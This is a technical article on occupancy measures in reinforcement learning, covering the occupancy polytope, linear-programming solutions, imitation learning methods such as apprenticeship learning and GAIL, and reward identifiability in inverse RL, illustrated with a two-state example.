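# Occupancy measures and the problem of specifying rewards

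## What an occupancy measure is

An occupancy measure records how often a policy, a rule for choosing actions, visits each state of an environment and takes each action there, with later visits counting less than earlier ones. The idea comes from operations research, where Alan Manne and others used it around 1960 to turn planning problems into linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum under linear constraints. It is now a standard tool in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards.

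A policy's expected reward equals the sum, over all states and actions, of occupancy times reward. The environment alone determines which occupancy measures are possible, and the reward assigns a weight to each state and action. If a designer chooses the wrong reward, the weights change but the range of possible behaviour stays the same. Because the set of possible occupancy measures has a simple shape, many questions about wrong, ambiguous or constrained rewards become questions of geometry.

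### Decision processes, policies and return

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice with a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, transition probabilities, a starting distribution and a discount factor. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. At each step, an agent observes the current state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The starting distribution μ gives the probability μ(s) that the first state is s.

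Policies differ in how much information they use. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, starts with the most general kind, which may choose an action based on everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so a table of probabilities π(a | s) describes it completely. A deterministic stationary policy always takes the same action in the same state. Grand-Clément uses "Markovian" for policies that may depend on the time step as well as the current state, while many other authors use it for stationary policies.

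A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, and R(s, a) denotes its value. Some authors also let it depend on the next state. Averaging such a reward over the next states, weighted by their probabilities, gives an R(s, a) with the same expectation, so R(s, a) is enough for computing expected reward.

The discount factor γ, a number of at least 0 and below 1, sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. The return of a policy π is its expected discounted reward:

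J(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights on the steps add up to 1, which puts the return on the same scale as the rewards. Many papers leave it out, which multiplies their returns by 1/(1 − γ) but doesn't change the ranking of policies.

An environment with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, is enough to show most of what follows. Both actions always succeed. The agent starts in A, and γ is 0.5, so the first step has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on.

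### From return to occupancy

The occupancy measure of a policy assigns to each state-action pair the total weight of the steps that the policy spends on it:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and Pr is the probability under the policy. These numbers are non-negative and sum to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, give a helpful reading of the definition. The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ form a probability distribution over time steps, so d(s, a) is the probability of finding the agent at the pair (s, a) if one looks at a random moment from that distribution. In the example one could toss a coin after every step, stop at the first heads, and note the last state and action. Over many runs the notes would converge to the occupancy measure.

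The link to return takes two lines. The expected reward at step t is the sum of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · R(s, a) over all pairs. Put this into the definition of J(π) and do the sum over time before the sum over pairs, which is legitimate because the discounted series converges. R(s, a) does not depend on t, so it comes out of the inner sum, and what remains inside is exactly d(s, a):

J(π) = Σ d(s, a) · R(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a)

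The occupancy measure d accounts for all the timing, and the reward enters only as a list of weights. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the factor 1 − γ, so its occupancy measures sum to 1/(1 − γ), or 2 in the example. Multiplying them by 1 − γ gives the normalised version.

In the two-state environment, a policy that moves to B at once and stays there has an occupancy of 1/2 for the pair (A, move), which is the weight of its first step. All later steps are at (B, stay), and their weights, 1/4 + 1/8 + …, also add up to 1/2. A policy that moves at every step is in A at every odd-numbered step, with total weight 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, and in B for the remaining 1/3. A policy that stays in A puts all its weight on (A, stay), whatever it would do in B, because it never gets there.

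| Policy | A stay | A move | B stay | B move | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | P |
| Move to B, then stay | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Q |
| Always move | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | T |
| Choose uniformly at random | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | |

### The flow constraints and the polytope

No policy can have an arbitrary list of four numbers as its occupancy measure. The first step always happens in A, for instance, so A must receive at least half of the total weight, and (0, 0, 1, 0) is out of reach. A set of linear equations, one per state, captures all such limits:

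Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

The last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The left side is the total occupancy of the state s, and the right side is its share of the starting weight plus the discounted inflow from every pair that can lead to it. Milosevic and Scherf derive the equation by separating the first step from the rest of the trajectory. A visit to s is either the first step or comes one step after a visit to some pair (s′, a′), and the extra step adds a factor of γ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the equations as a conservation law, under which the discounted rate of entering a state equals the rate of leaving it.

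We can check this at the corner T, where state A has occupancy 2/3 and state B has occupancy 1/3. A's starting share is 1/2, and its inflow comes from (A, stay), which has occupancy 0, and (B, move), which has occupancy 1/3. Half of that inflow is 1/6, and 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. B has no starting share and receives half of the 2/3 on (A, move), which is 1/3.

Conversely, every non-negative solution of the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy. Karwowski and colleagues take this from a theorem in Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994). Allowing policies to use the whole history adds no further occupancy measures. Summing the equations over all states shows that the entries must sum to 1, so normalisation is not a separate condition.

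Occupancy measures are the solutions of linear equations and inequalities, so they form a convex set with flat sides, called the occupancy polytope. The set is bounded because every entry lies between 0 and 1. An occupancy measure has |S||A| entries, and the |S| flow constraints remove |S| degrees of freedom, so the polytope has dimension |S|(|A| − 1). If no policy can reach some state, all the entries for that state are zero and the polytope has a lower dimension. The example has four entries and two equations, so its polytope is a two-dimensional figure in four-dimensional space, the triangle with corners P, Q and T.

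The triangle's corners come from deterministic policies, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that this holds in general. From the occupancy measure of a randomised policy, they subtract a multiple of the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy that uses only actions the randomised policy also uses. They choose the largest multiple that leaves no entry negative. At least one entry drops to zero, so the remainder, once rescaled, involves fewer random choices, and repeating the step eventually leaves a multiple of the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. For the uniform policy, the first step can remove 0.375 of T, which reduces the entry for (B, move) to zero. The second then removes 0.25 of Q, which reduces the entries for (A, move) and (B, stay) to zero and leaves 0.375 of P. The uniform policy therefore lies inside the triangle at 0.375 P + 0.25 Q + 0.375 T.

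The example has four deterministic policies, but the triangle has only three corners. The two policies that stay in A differ in what they would do in B, but they never visit B, so they share the corner P. If the agent started in A or B with equal probability, all four policies would have different occupancies and the triangle would become a quadrilateral.

Mixing policies is different from mixing their occupancy measures. An agent that tosses a coin once at the start, then always stays or always moves, has the occupancy (1/2, 1/3, 0, 1/6), halfway between P and T. An agent that tosses a coin at every step follows the uniform policy, whose occupancy is a different point in the triangle. Suppose that the only reward is 1 for staying in B, and let p and q be the probabilities of moving when in A and when in B. The return is then the third entry of the occupancy measure, but as a function of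 the policy it is p(1 − q)/(1 + p + q), which is curved. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that return is always a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities.

### Finding the best policy as a linear program

Finding a policy with the highest return now means maximising Σ d(s, a) R(s, a) over the polytope. The objective and the constraints are both linear, so this is a linear program. Manne (1959) proposed this approach for problems with an infinite time horizon in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*. His unknowns were the joint probabilities of being in state i and making decision j, and he offered the method as an alternative to Richard Bellman's functional equations, which define the value of each state recursively. The published version, *Linear Programming and Sequential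 Decisions*, appeared in 1960 with an inventory control example. Puterman's textbook made the discounted form standard, and Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) used the same variables to develop a theory of decisions under several simultaneous constraints.

A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is optimal. This is convenient in medicine, for example, where Grand-Clément notes that a treatment rule that depends on a random number generator would be hard to explain to practitioners. The linear program is also much smaller than a list of policies. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are more than a million deterministic policies, while the linear program has 40 unknowns and 20 equations.

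If the agent in the example gets a reward of 1 for staying in B, r for staying in A, and 0 for moving, the corners P, Q and T have returns r, 1/2 and 0. When r is below 1/2, the best policy goes to B and stays there, and when r is above 1/2, it never leaves A. When r is exactly 1/2, every point on the edge between P and Q is optimal. Changing r therefore has no effect on the best policy unless r reaches or crosses 1/2.

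Every linear program has a companion, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual has one unknown v(s) for each state. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write the two programs side by side. The dual is to make

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s)

as small as possible, subject to v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a. The number v(s) is a claim about how much discounted reward is available from s onwards, without the factor 1 − γ. The constraints require that no single action, followed by the claimed value of the next state, beats the claim. The smallest numbers that pass are the true optimal values.

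With r = 1/4, the constraint for (B, stay) is v(B) ≥ 1 + v(B)/2, so v(B) must be at least 2. The constraint for (A, move) is v(A) ≥ v(B)/2, so v(A) must be at least 1. The values v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 2 also satisfy the other two constraints, and (1 − γ) v(A) = 1/2 equals the return of Q, as expected from duality. The constraints for (A, move) and (B, stay), the two pairs that the optimal policy uses, hold with equality. The constraint for (A, stay) holds strictly, since its right-hand side is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 and v(A) = 1. r could rise by the difference, 1/4, before staying in A became as good as moving.

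Van Roy (2025), in *Linear Programming*, works through a very similar environment, with γ = 0.9 and actions that fail one time in ten. The reward is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The constraints that hold with equality are again those of the optimal actions, which are staying in the first state and moving out of the second. He also shows that any positive weights on the states give the same optimal values, so the starting distribution does not affect these values as long as it gives every state some probability.

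### Recovering the policy

A solution of the linear program is a list of occupancies, and someone who wants to act on it needs a policy. On every state with positive occupancy, division is enough:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′)

The formula divides the weight on the state-action pair by the weight on the state, which gives the probability of the action in that state. The notes *Linear programming formulation* add that the resulting stationary policy has exactly the original occupancy measure. For the point halfway between P and T, (1/2, 1/3, 0, 1/6), the formula gives a probability of moving from A of (1/3)/(5/6) = 2/5 and a probability of moving from B of 1. This stationary policy has the same occupancy measure as the agent that tosses a coin once at the start, although their typical runs differ.

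For a state that the policy never visits, the formula would divide zero by zero. P contains no information about behaviour in B, so any choice there is compatible with it. This does no harm as long as the environment and the starting state remain as the model describes them. If something outside the model caused an agent to end up in B, neither the reward nor the linear program would have determined how it acts there.

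An occupancy measure has to include actions as well as states, because different policies can spend the same share of time in each state. The policy that always moves spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B. So does a policy that moves out of A with probability 1/2 and then stays in B for good, whose full occupancy measure is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). With a reward of 1 for staying in B, the first policy has a return of 0 and the second a return of 1/3. If the reward depends on the state alone, state occupancies are enough to compute the return, but they still do not identify the policy.

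### How far the picture reaches

The polytope is exact under the assumptions made so far, including that the agent can see which state it is in. Müller and Montúfar study agents that see only partial observations and have no memory, and find that polynomial constraints then replace some of the linear ones. If the agent in the example cannot tell A from B, it has to move with the same probability p in both. The possible occupancy measures then form a curve from P to T that bends through the interior of the triangle and passes through the uniform policy. With a reward of 1 for staying in B, both ends of the curve have a return of 0, and the best policy is no longer at a corner but moves with a probability of about 0.37.

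In large systems, the polytope is too big to write out and serves mostly as an aid to reasoning. Van Roy describes an attempt to apply the value form of the linear program to Tetris, where each state is a configuration of the wall together with a falling piece. The full program has far too many constraints to solve, so he and Vivek Farias approximated the values with 22 simple features of the wall, such as column heights and the number of holes, and kept only the constraints for a sample of states. Karwowski and colleagues point out that one can estimate occupancy measures from simulated runs, though this takes a lot of computation and the estimates are noisy.

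This picture is most useful for reasoning about rewards when the error is in the weights. Suppose staying in A is really worth 0.4, but the designer enters 0.6. The triangle stays the same, but the optimum moves from Q to P, and the true return falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Both the error and the lost return can be read off the corners. It is less clear whether the picture reveals the problem when observed behaviour fits several rewards equally well, when the designer's goal is not a weighted sum of occupancies, or when the order of events matters.

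## Imitating an expert by matching occupancy

For many tasks it is easier to demonstrate good behaviour than to write a reward for it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane and many other factors. They could drive competently, but did not believe they could write down the right weights for these factors. Imitation learning avoids this problem. An expert demonstrates the task, and a learner tries to behave the same way without receiving a reward.

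Occupancy measures give "in the same way" a precise meaning. Return is the sum of occupancy times reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return under every Markovian reward, including the one that the expert had in mind and nobody wrote down. If the match is only approximate, the difference in return is

J(π) − J(π_E) = Σ (d(s, a) − d_E(s, a)) · R(s, a)

where π_E is the expert's policy and d_E its occupancy measure. The absolute value of each term is at most |d(s, a) − d_E(s, a)| times R_max, the largest absolute reward. Adding up the terms gives the matching bound:

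|J(π) − J(π_E)| ≤ R_max · Σ |d(s, a) − d_E(s, a)|

The sum on the right is the L1 distance between the two occupancy measures. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no state-action pair in common. In the two-state example, the distance between corners Q and T is 1/6 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1. With a reward of 1 for staying in B, their returns are 1/2 and 0, so the gap is 1/2 and the bound is 1. Subtracting 1/2 from every reward lowers both returns equally, so the gap doesn't change. But it halves R_max, which lowers the bound to 1/2, the same as the gap.

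### Copying actions one state at a time

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to fit π(a | s) to the demonstrations, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. Cloning needs no access to the environment, but it measures errors only in states the expert visited. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes, a small error can take a robot into a state that is rare in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another error, so errors compound.

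Suppose the expert always stays in A, so that its occupancy measure is P, and a clone stays in A with probability 0.99 at each step. The demonstrations never visit B, so they don't determine what the clone does there. If it stays in B, its occupancy for (A, stay) is still 0.98 with γ = 0.5. With γ = 0.99, where steps far in the future matter much more, this falls to 0.50, and nearly all the rest is on (B, stay). The error rate in A is 1% in both cases. If the clone instead moved back from B at once, its occupancy for (A, stay) would be 0.98 even with γ = 0.99.

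A standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner runs its current policy, the expert gives the correct action for each state the policy reached, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. This requires the expert to remain available during training.

Recent work describes compounding errors more precisely. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that, for discrete states and actions, changing the loss function can be enough to keep performance from getting worse as tasks get longer. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found a strong dependence on length in partially observable control tasks, and attributed it more to policy classes that cannot represent the expert than to a shortage of data.

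Imitation is harder in continuous control. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof by Max Simchowitz and colleagues that no change to the learning procedure alone can rule out exponential compounding of errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a setting in which the error of a policy that uses only the current state can grow as 2^H over H steps. Action chunking, which predicts k actions at a time, reduces the growth to (k + 1)^(H/k). Acting on delayed observations gives the same reduction, so the benefit comes from predicting actions from earlier states and does not require fewer decisions.

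Occupancy matching deals with drift by running the learner in the environment, so drifting into B changes the learner's occupancy measure. In the example with γ = 0.99, the L1 distance between the clone's occupancy measure and the expert's is about 1, half the maximum, even though 99% of the clone's decisions in A are correct.

### Apprenticeship learning

A full occupancy measure has far too many entries to estimate from a few demonstrations of driving. Abbeel and Ng assume instead that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. A feature might record whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit another car. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted averages of the features:

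μᵢ(π) = Σ d(s, a) · φᵢ(s, a)

The return is then the sum of wᵢ μᵢ(π) over the features. If a policy's feature expectations are within Euclidean distance ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's for all permitted weights. The features project the occupancy polytope onto only k dimensions, and the learner has to match the expert's position there.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
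2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

In the triangle example, we use the four state-action pairs as features, so the feature expectations are the occupancy measure, and we take the uniform policy as the expert. The algorithm starts from P. Its first weights are negative for (A, stay) and positive for the other three pairs, and the best policy for these weights is T. The next weights are positive only for (B, stay), and the best policy for them is Q. The expert lies inside the triangle with corners P, T and Q, so no weights can separate it from all three, and the algorithm stops.

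The output is a list of policies. A designer can inspect them and choose one, or the learner can mix them by drawing one at the start of each run. Here the right weights are the ones already found for the uniform policy. In general, k + 1 policies are enough.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of iterations is at most of order (k/ε²) log(k/ε), on the normalised scale, and that (2k/ε²) log(2k/δ) demonstrations suffice to get within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ. For the 15 features in their driving experiment, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 19,000 demonstrations. The experiment used a single two-minute demonstration for each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. In that style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the human driver and 0.133 for the learned policy. The match was looser for the lanes, with 0.47 and 0.32 for the middle lane.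 A rough imitation thus took much less data than the guarantee requires, though the experimenters picked the policies by inspection.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights in step 2 as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from all the policies found so far. The learner then looks for a policy that the classifier mislabels as the expert. The weights are not guaranteed to be close to the expert's reward, even though they look like a guess at it.

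### A game and a linear program

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) recasts the problem as a zero-sum game. The apprentice chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the feature weights that make the apprentice score worst relative to the expert. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer has to know for each feature whether more of it is good. The apprentice can always match the expert's score by copying the expert, and sometimes it can do better.

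Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, turned the game into one linear program over occupancy measures. Its unknowns are d and a margin b:

maximise b, subject to Σ d(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) − Jᵢ(π_E) ≥ b for every i

together with the flow constraints. Each Rᵢ is one of the features, treated as a reward, and Jᵢ(π_E) is the expert's return under it. Dividing the solution by the state occupancies, as before, gives a single stationary policy in place of a mixture. On a grid of 48 by 48 cells with 2,304 features, the program took 11 seconds, while the iterative methods took between 19 and 39 minutes.

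Suppose the expert in the two-state example is T, which always moves, and the designer knows that only staying has value but doesn't know in which state. R₁ is 1 for staying in A and R₂ is 1 for staying in B, so the expert earns 0 under both. The solution is (1/3)P + (2/3)Q, whose occupancy measure is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). It earns 1/3 under either reward and therefore under any weighting of the two. The apprentice beats the expert because the designer has supplied information that the demonstrations lack. A designer without such knowledge can add the negative of each feature to the list. Any gain on a feature is then a loss on its negative, so the apprentice's best margin over the expert is zero, and it has to match the expert's feature expectations exactly.

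Syed and colleagues saw the same effect in a driving simulator with rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast but hit other cars and left the road. Over 10,000 random choices of reward weights, this expert had an average normalised return of 0.83, the linear program's policy 0.88, and the policy from Syed and Schapire's iterative algorithm 0.98. Policies with the same worst-case margin are equally good solutions to the linear program, which may explain why its policy had a lower return than the iterative algorithm's.

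### Generative adversarial imitation learning

These methods depend on a good list of features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, removed this requirement with a method now known as GAIL. Their starting point is entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the expert does as well as possible relative to the best competing policy, where policies also earn a bonus H(π) for randomness. They prove that inferring such a reward and then training a policy on it gives the same policy as solving

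minimise ψ*(d − d_E) − H(π)

The function ψ* measures the mismatch between the two occupancy measures, and its form depends on the penalty ψ that the inference step places on rewards. If there is no penalty, the problem is to find the most random policy whose occupancy measure satisfies d(s, a) = d_E(s, a) for every state-action pair. The reward values are the dual variables of these constraints, one for each pair, much as the values v(s) were the dual variables of the flow constraints. A learner that only needs the policy can therefore match occupancies directly, without inferring a reward.

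Matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly is a poor goal when data are limited, because demonstrations in a large environment miss most state-action pairs and the learner would have to avoid every pair they miss. If the penalty instead restricts rewards to weighted sums of given features, we get the earlier apprenticeship methods. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that allows any reward of a fixed sign and turns ψ* into the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant. This divergence compares each of the two distributions with their average, and it is zero only if they are equal.

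Computing it doesn't require an explicit occupancy measure. A classifier called the discriminator receives state-action pairs from the learner and from the expert in equal proportion, and estimates the probability D(s, a) that a pair came from the learner. The best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = d(s, a) / (d(s, a) + d_E(s, a))

so D/(1 − D) is the density ratio d/d_E. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a discriminator to estimate the same kind of ratio relative to a trusted policy.

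Each round of GAIL's training has three steps. First, the learner runs its current policy and records the state-action pairs. It then takes a gradient step to make the discriminator, a neural network, better at telling these pairs from the expert's. Finally, it adjusts the policy, also a neural network, slightly to reduce the expected cost, where the cost of a pair is log D(s, a). Ho and Ermon limit how much each update can change the policy because the gradient estimates are noisy.

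If the expert is T and the learner starts with the uniform policy, the best discriminator gives 1 for both staying actions, because the expert never stays. It gives 0.36 for (A, move) and 0.27 for (B, move). The costs are therefore 0 for staying, −1.02 for moving in A and −1.30 for moving in B, which pushes the learner towards always moving. Once the occupancies match, D is 1/2 on every pair the two policies visit.

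Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained experts on the true rewards, recorded demonstrations of about 50 steps each, and compared GAIL with cloning and with two feature-based methods. The table shows average scores on three of the tasks and includes only one of the feature-based methods, Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
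|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 |

Humanoid is a walking task with 376 observed quantities, and GAIL reached the expert's level there with about 4,000 demonstrated steps. Where GAIL scored higher than the expert, the difference was well within the expert's own variation between runs. On Ant, feature matching did much worse than random actions, which score about −70. Cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, a task with a simple two-jointed arm, where cloning scored −11 from four demonstrations and GAIL scored −67. GAIL also needed 75 million simulator steps to train on Humanoid, about as many as Ho and Ermon needed to train an expert from the true reward.

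### What later work has established

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) linked this approach to cloning by showing that, with unlimited data, the max-min problem behind GAIL has the same solutions as maximum-likelihood fitting of the policies that the permitted rewards induce. For rewards linear in given features, they also proved that the avoidable part of the imitation error, measured as a KL divergence between whole trajectories, falls in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations, whereas earlier guarantees for such methods fell only as 1/√n. Cloning has comparable guarantees when its policy class contains the expert, so neither approach always needs fewer demonstrations. Learning a reward is preferable when the expert's reward has a simple form but its policy doesn't, and cloning is preferable in the opposite case.

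Adversarial training has worked less well in engineering practice. *DriveMLP* (2026), on autonomous driving, describes it as resource-intensive and unstable at scale, and replaces the discriminator with a fixed reward that decreases with distance from the expert's trajectory. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, reports mixed results from attempts to match occupancies using stored data alone, and cites a finding that differences in network architecture and regularisation could explain all of the improvement over a strong cloning baseline. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, estimate occupancy by fitting a probability model to the visited states. The error depends on the size of the model, not the number of states.

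Another line of work changes the measure of mismatch. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this measure as the central choice in imitation. If the expert is P, neither Q nor T shares a state-action pair with it, so both have the maximum Jensen–Shannon divergence from P. Optimal transport instead measures how far the weight of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If the distance between two pairs depends only on whether their states match, T is closer to P than Q is, because T spends 2/3 of its time in A and Q only 1/2.

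*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) applies these ideas to language models. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, so full matching would compare occupancies over all state-action pairs. The paper's method, PARED, gives one reward to each complete response and matches the distribution of features computed from the responses. This is a weaker requirement than matching the responses themselves, unless the features preserve everything about a response.

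### When a feature is missing

The triangle shows how much can be lost by matching only feature expectations instead of occupancy. Suppose the expert is T and the only feature is "being in B". The expert spends 1/3 of its time in B, so its feature expectation is 1/3. P has a feature expectation of 0 and Q has 1/2, so the mixture (1/3)P + (2/3)Q also has 1/3. Feature matching therefore cannot distinguish this mixture from the expert.

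Suppose the true reward is 1 for moving in B and 0 for everything else. The expert earns 1/3. The mixture always stays in B, so it earns 0. The same mixture guaranteed 1/3 in the game above, where the designer knew that only staying had value. More demonstrations would not help, because the feature expectation is already exact.

Abbeel and Ng prove that if a weighted sum of the features can only approximate the true reward, the loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the best approximation. A small error therefore guarantees a small loss. In the example, the best approximation is a reward of 1/2 for being in B. This is wrong by 1/2 for both actions there, and the resulting loss is the expert's entire return.

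A discriminator that receives both state and action would detect the difference, since the mixture never moves in B and the expert never stays there. Full occupancy matching therefore removes this difference, but it cannot do so if the recorded state omits something the reward depends on. A designer who doesn't know the reward also has no sure way to check that the features or recorded states include everything it depends on.

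### What matching cannot do

An apprentice that perfectly matches the expert's occupancy measure gets the same return as the expert, including any loss from the expert's mistakes. If the expert is T and the true reward is 1 for staying in B, perfect imitation has a return of 0, although Q would have a return of 1/2. The apprentices that beat their experts in the work of Syed and colleagues relied on knowing which features were good. Without information of this kind, any departure from the expert's occupancy measure could reduce the return under the true reward.

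Matching also doesn't explain why the expert acted as it did. Kang points out that GAIL's discriminator, which can look like a learned reward, estimates the logarithm of a density ratio, and that at a perfect match it is 1/2 everywhere and carries no information about the reward. Not knowing the reward matters when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark's high tax on new cars, which had varied too little for past behaviour alone to show what a cut would do. Economists had to infer what car buyers wanted before they could compute how buyers would respond to other tax rates.

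The same difficulty arises with two experts who both always stay in A. For the first, staying in A is worth 0.6 and staying in B is worth 1, but with γ = 0.5 moving to B is not worthwhile. For the second, only staying in A is worth anything. If the starting state changes to B, the old occupancy measure P can no longer be matched exactly. A learner that gets as close to it as possible goes back to A, as only the second expert would, since the first would stay in B. Telling the experts apart would require knowing their rewards, which can't be determined from P because it is compatible with both.

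## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what stays undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward behind an expert's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) and recognised that it has no unique solution. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies have the same return and are therefore optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with any behaviour. Many less trivial rewards are also consistent with the expert's behaviour, and the occupancy polytope shows which ones.

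### The cone of rewards behind a behaviour

Suppose the expert in the two-state example always moves, so its occupancy measure is T. A reward makes this behaviour optimal if the return of T is at least as high as the returns of P and Q. No other comparison matters, because every point of the triangle is a mixture of its corners. Clearing the fractions gives one inequality for P and one for Q:

2 R(A, move) + R(B, move) ≥ 3 R(A, stay)

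R(A, move) + 2 R(B, move) ≥ 3 R(B, stay)

If two rewards explain T, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either, so the rewards that explain T form a cone. Kim and colleagues (2026) describe it as the normal cone of the polytope at that corner, meaning the set of directions in which no point of the polytope lies further out than the corner. Every corner has such a cone. Together the cones cover all possible rewards, and they overlap only at rewards for which two or more corners tie for the highest return.

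The dual linear program describes the same cone in another way. If the expert is optimal, its reward has the form

R(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − c(s, a)

where c(s, a) is 0 for the pairs that the expert uses and at least 0 for all others. Every choice of v and c that meets these conditions gives a reward in the cone. Optimal behaviour therefore leaves two things open. One is the value v(s) of being in each state, and the other is how bad the actions are that the expert never takes.

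Ng and Russell studied rewards that depend only on the state. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), they used a linear program to pick the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but nothing in the behaviour implies that the true reward separates the policies by a wide margin. The two experts from the previous section both always stay in A. Under the first expert's reward, 0.6 for staying in A and 1 for staying in B, P beats the next-best corner by only 0.1. Under a reward of 1 for staying in A and 0 for everything else, the margin is 1. A margin criterion would attribute this last reward to both experts.

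### Policy, ranking or reward

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. To act well in the same environment, the learner needs a reward with the right optimal policies. If its optimiser may stop short of the optimum, as most do in practice, the reward must also rank all other policies correctly. To explain the expert or predict behaviour elsewhere, the learner may need the expert's actual reward.

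An optimal expert's behaviour reveals little about the reward except which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every environment, except those with one state and two actions, has rewards that share the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. A reward of 1 for staying in B gives policies P, Q and T returns of 0, 0.5 and 0. Adding a reward of 0.4 for staying in A changes the returns to 0.4, 0.5 and 0. Q is best under both rewards, but P and T tie only under the first.

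Observed behaviour may not determine even which policies are optimal. Observing T shows that T is optimal, but not that P and Q are worse, and a learner that infers a reward of zero everywhere would treat every policy as optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that an expert's policy determines the full set of optimal policies if the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability. However, the learner must know that policy in all states, and recorded runs cover only the states the expert visits.

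### Additions that no policy can feel

Adding a reward whose return is the same for every policy shifts all returns by the same amount, so it changes no ranking. Ng and colleagues introduced the standard example, potential shaping, in 1999. A designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds

F(s, a) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The return of this addition is Σ d(s, a) F(s, a). If we collect the terms that contain the potential of one state s, its coefficient is the discounted inflow into s minus the occupancy of s. By the flow constraints, this difference is −(1 − γ) μ(s) for every policy. The total is therefore

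Σ d(s, a) F(s, a) = −(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) Φ(s)

and the occupancy measure has dropped out.

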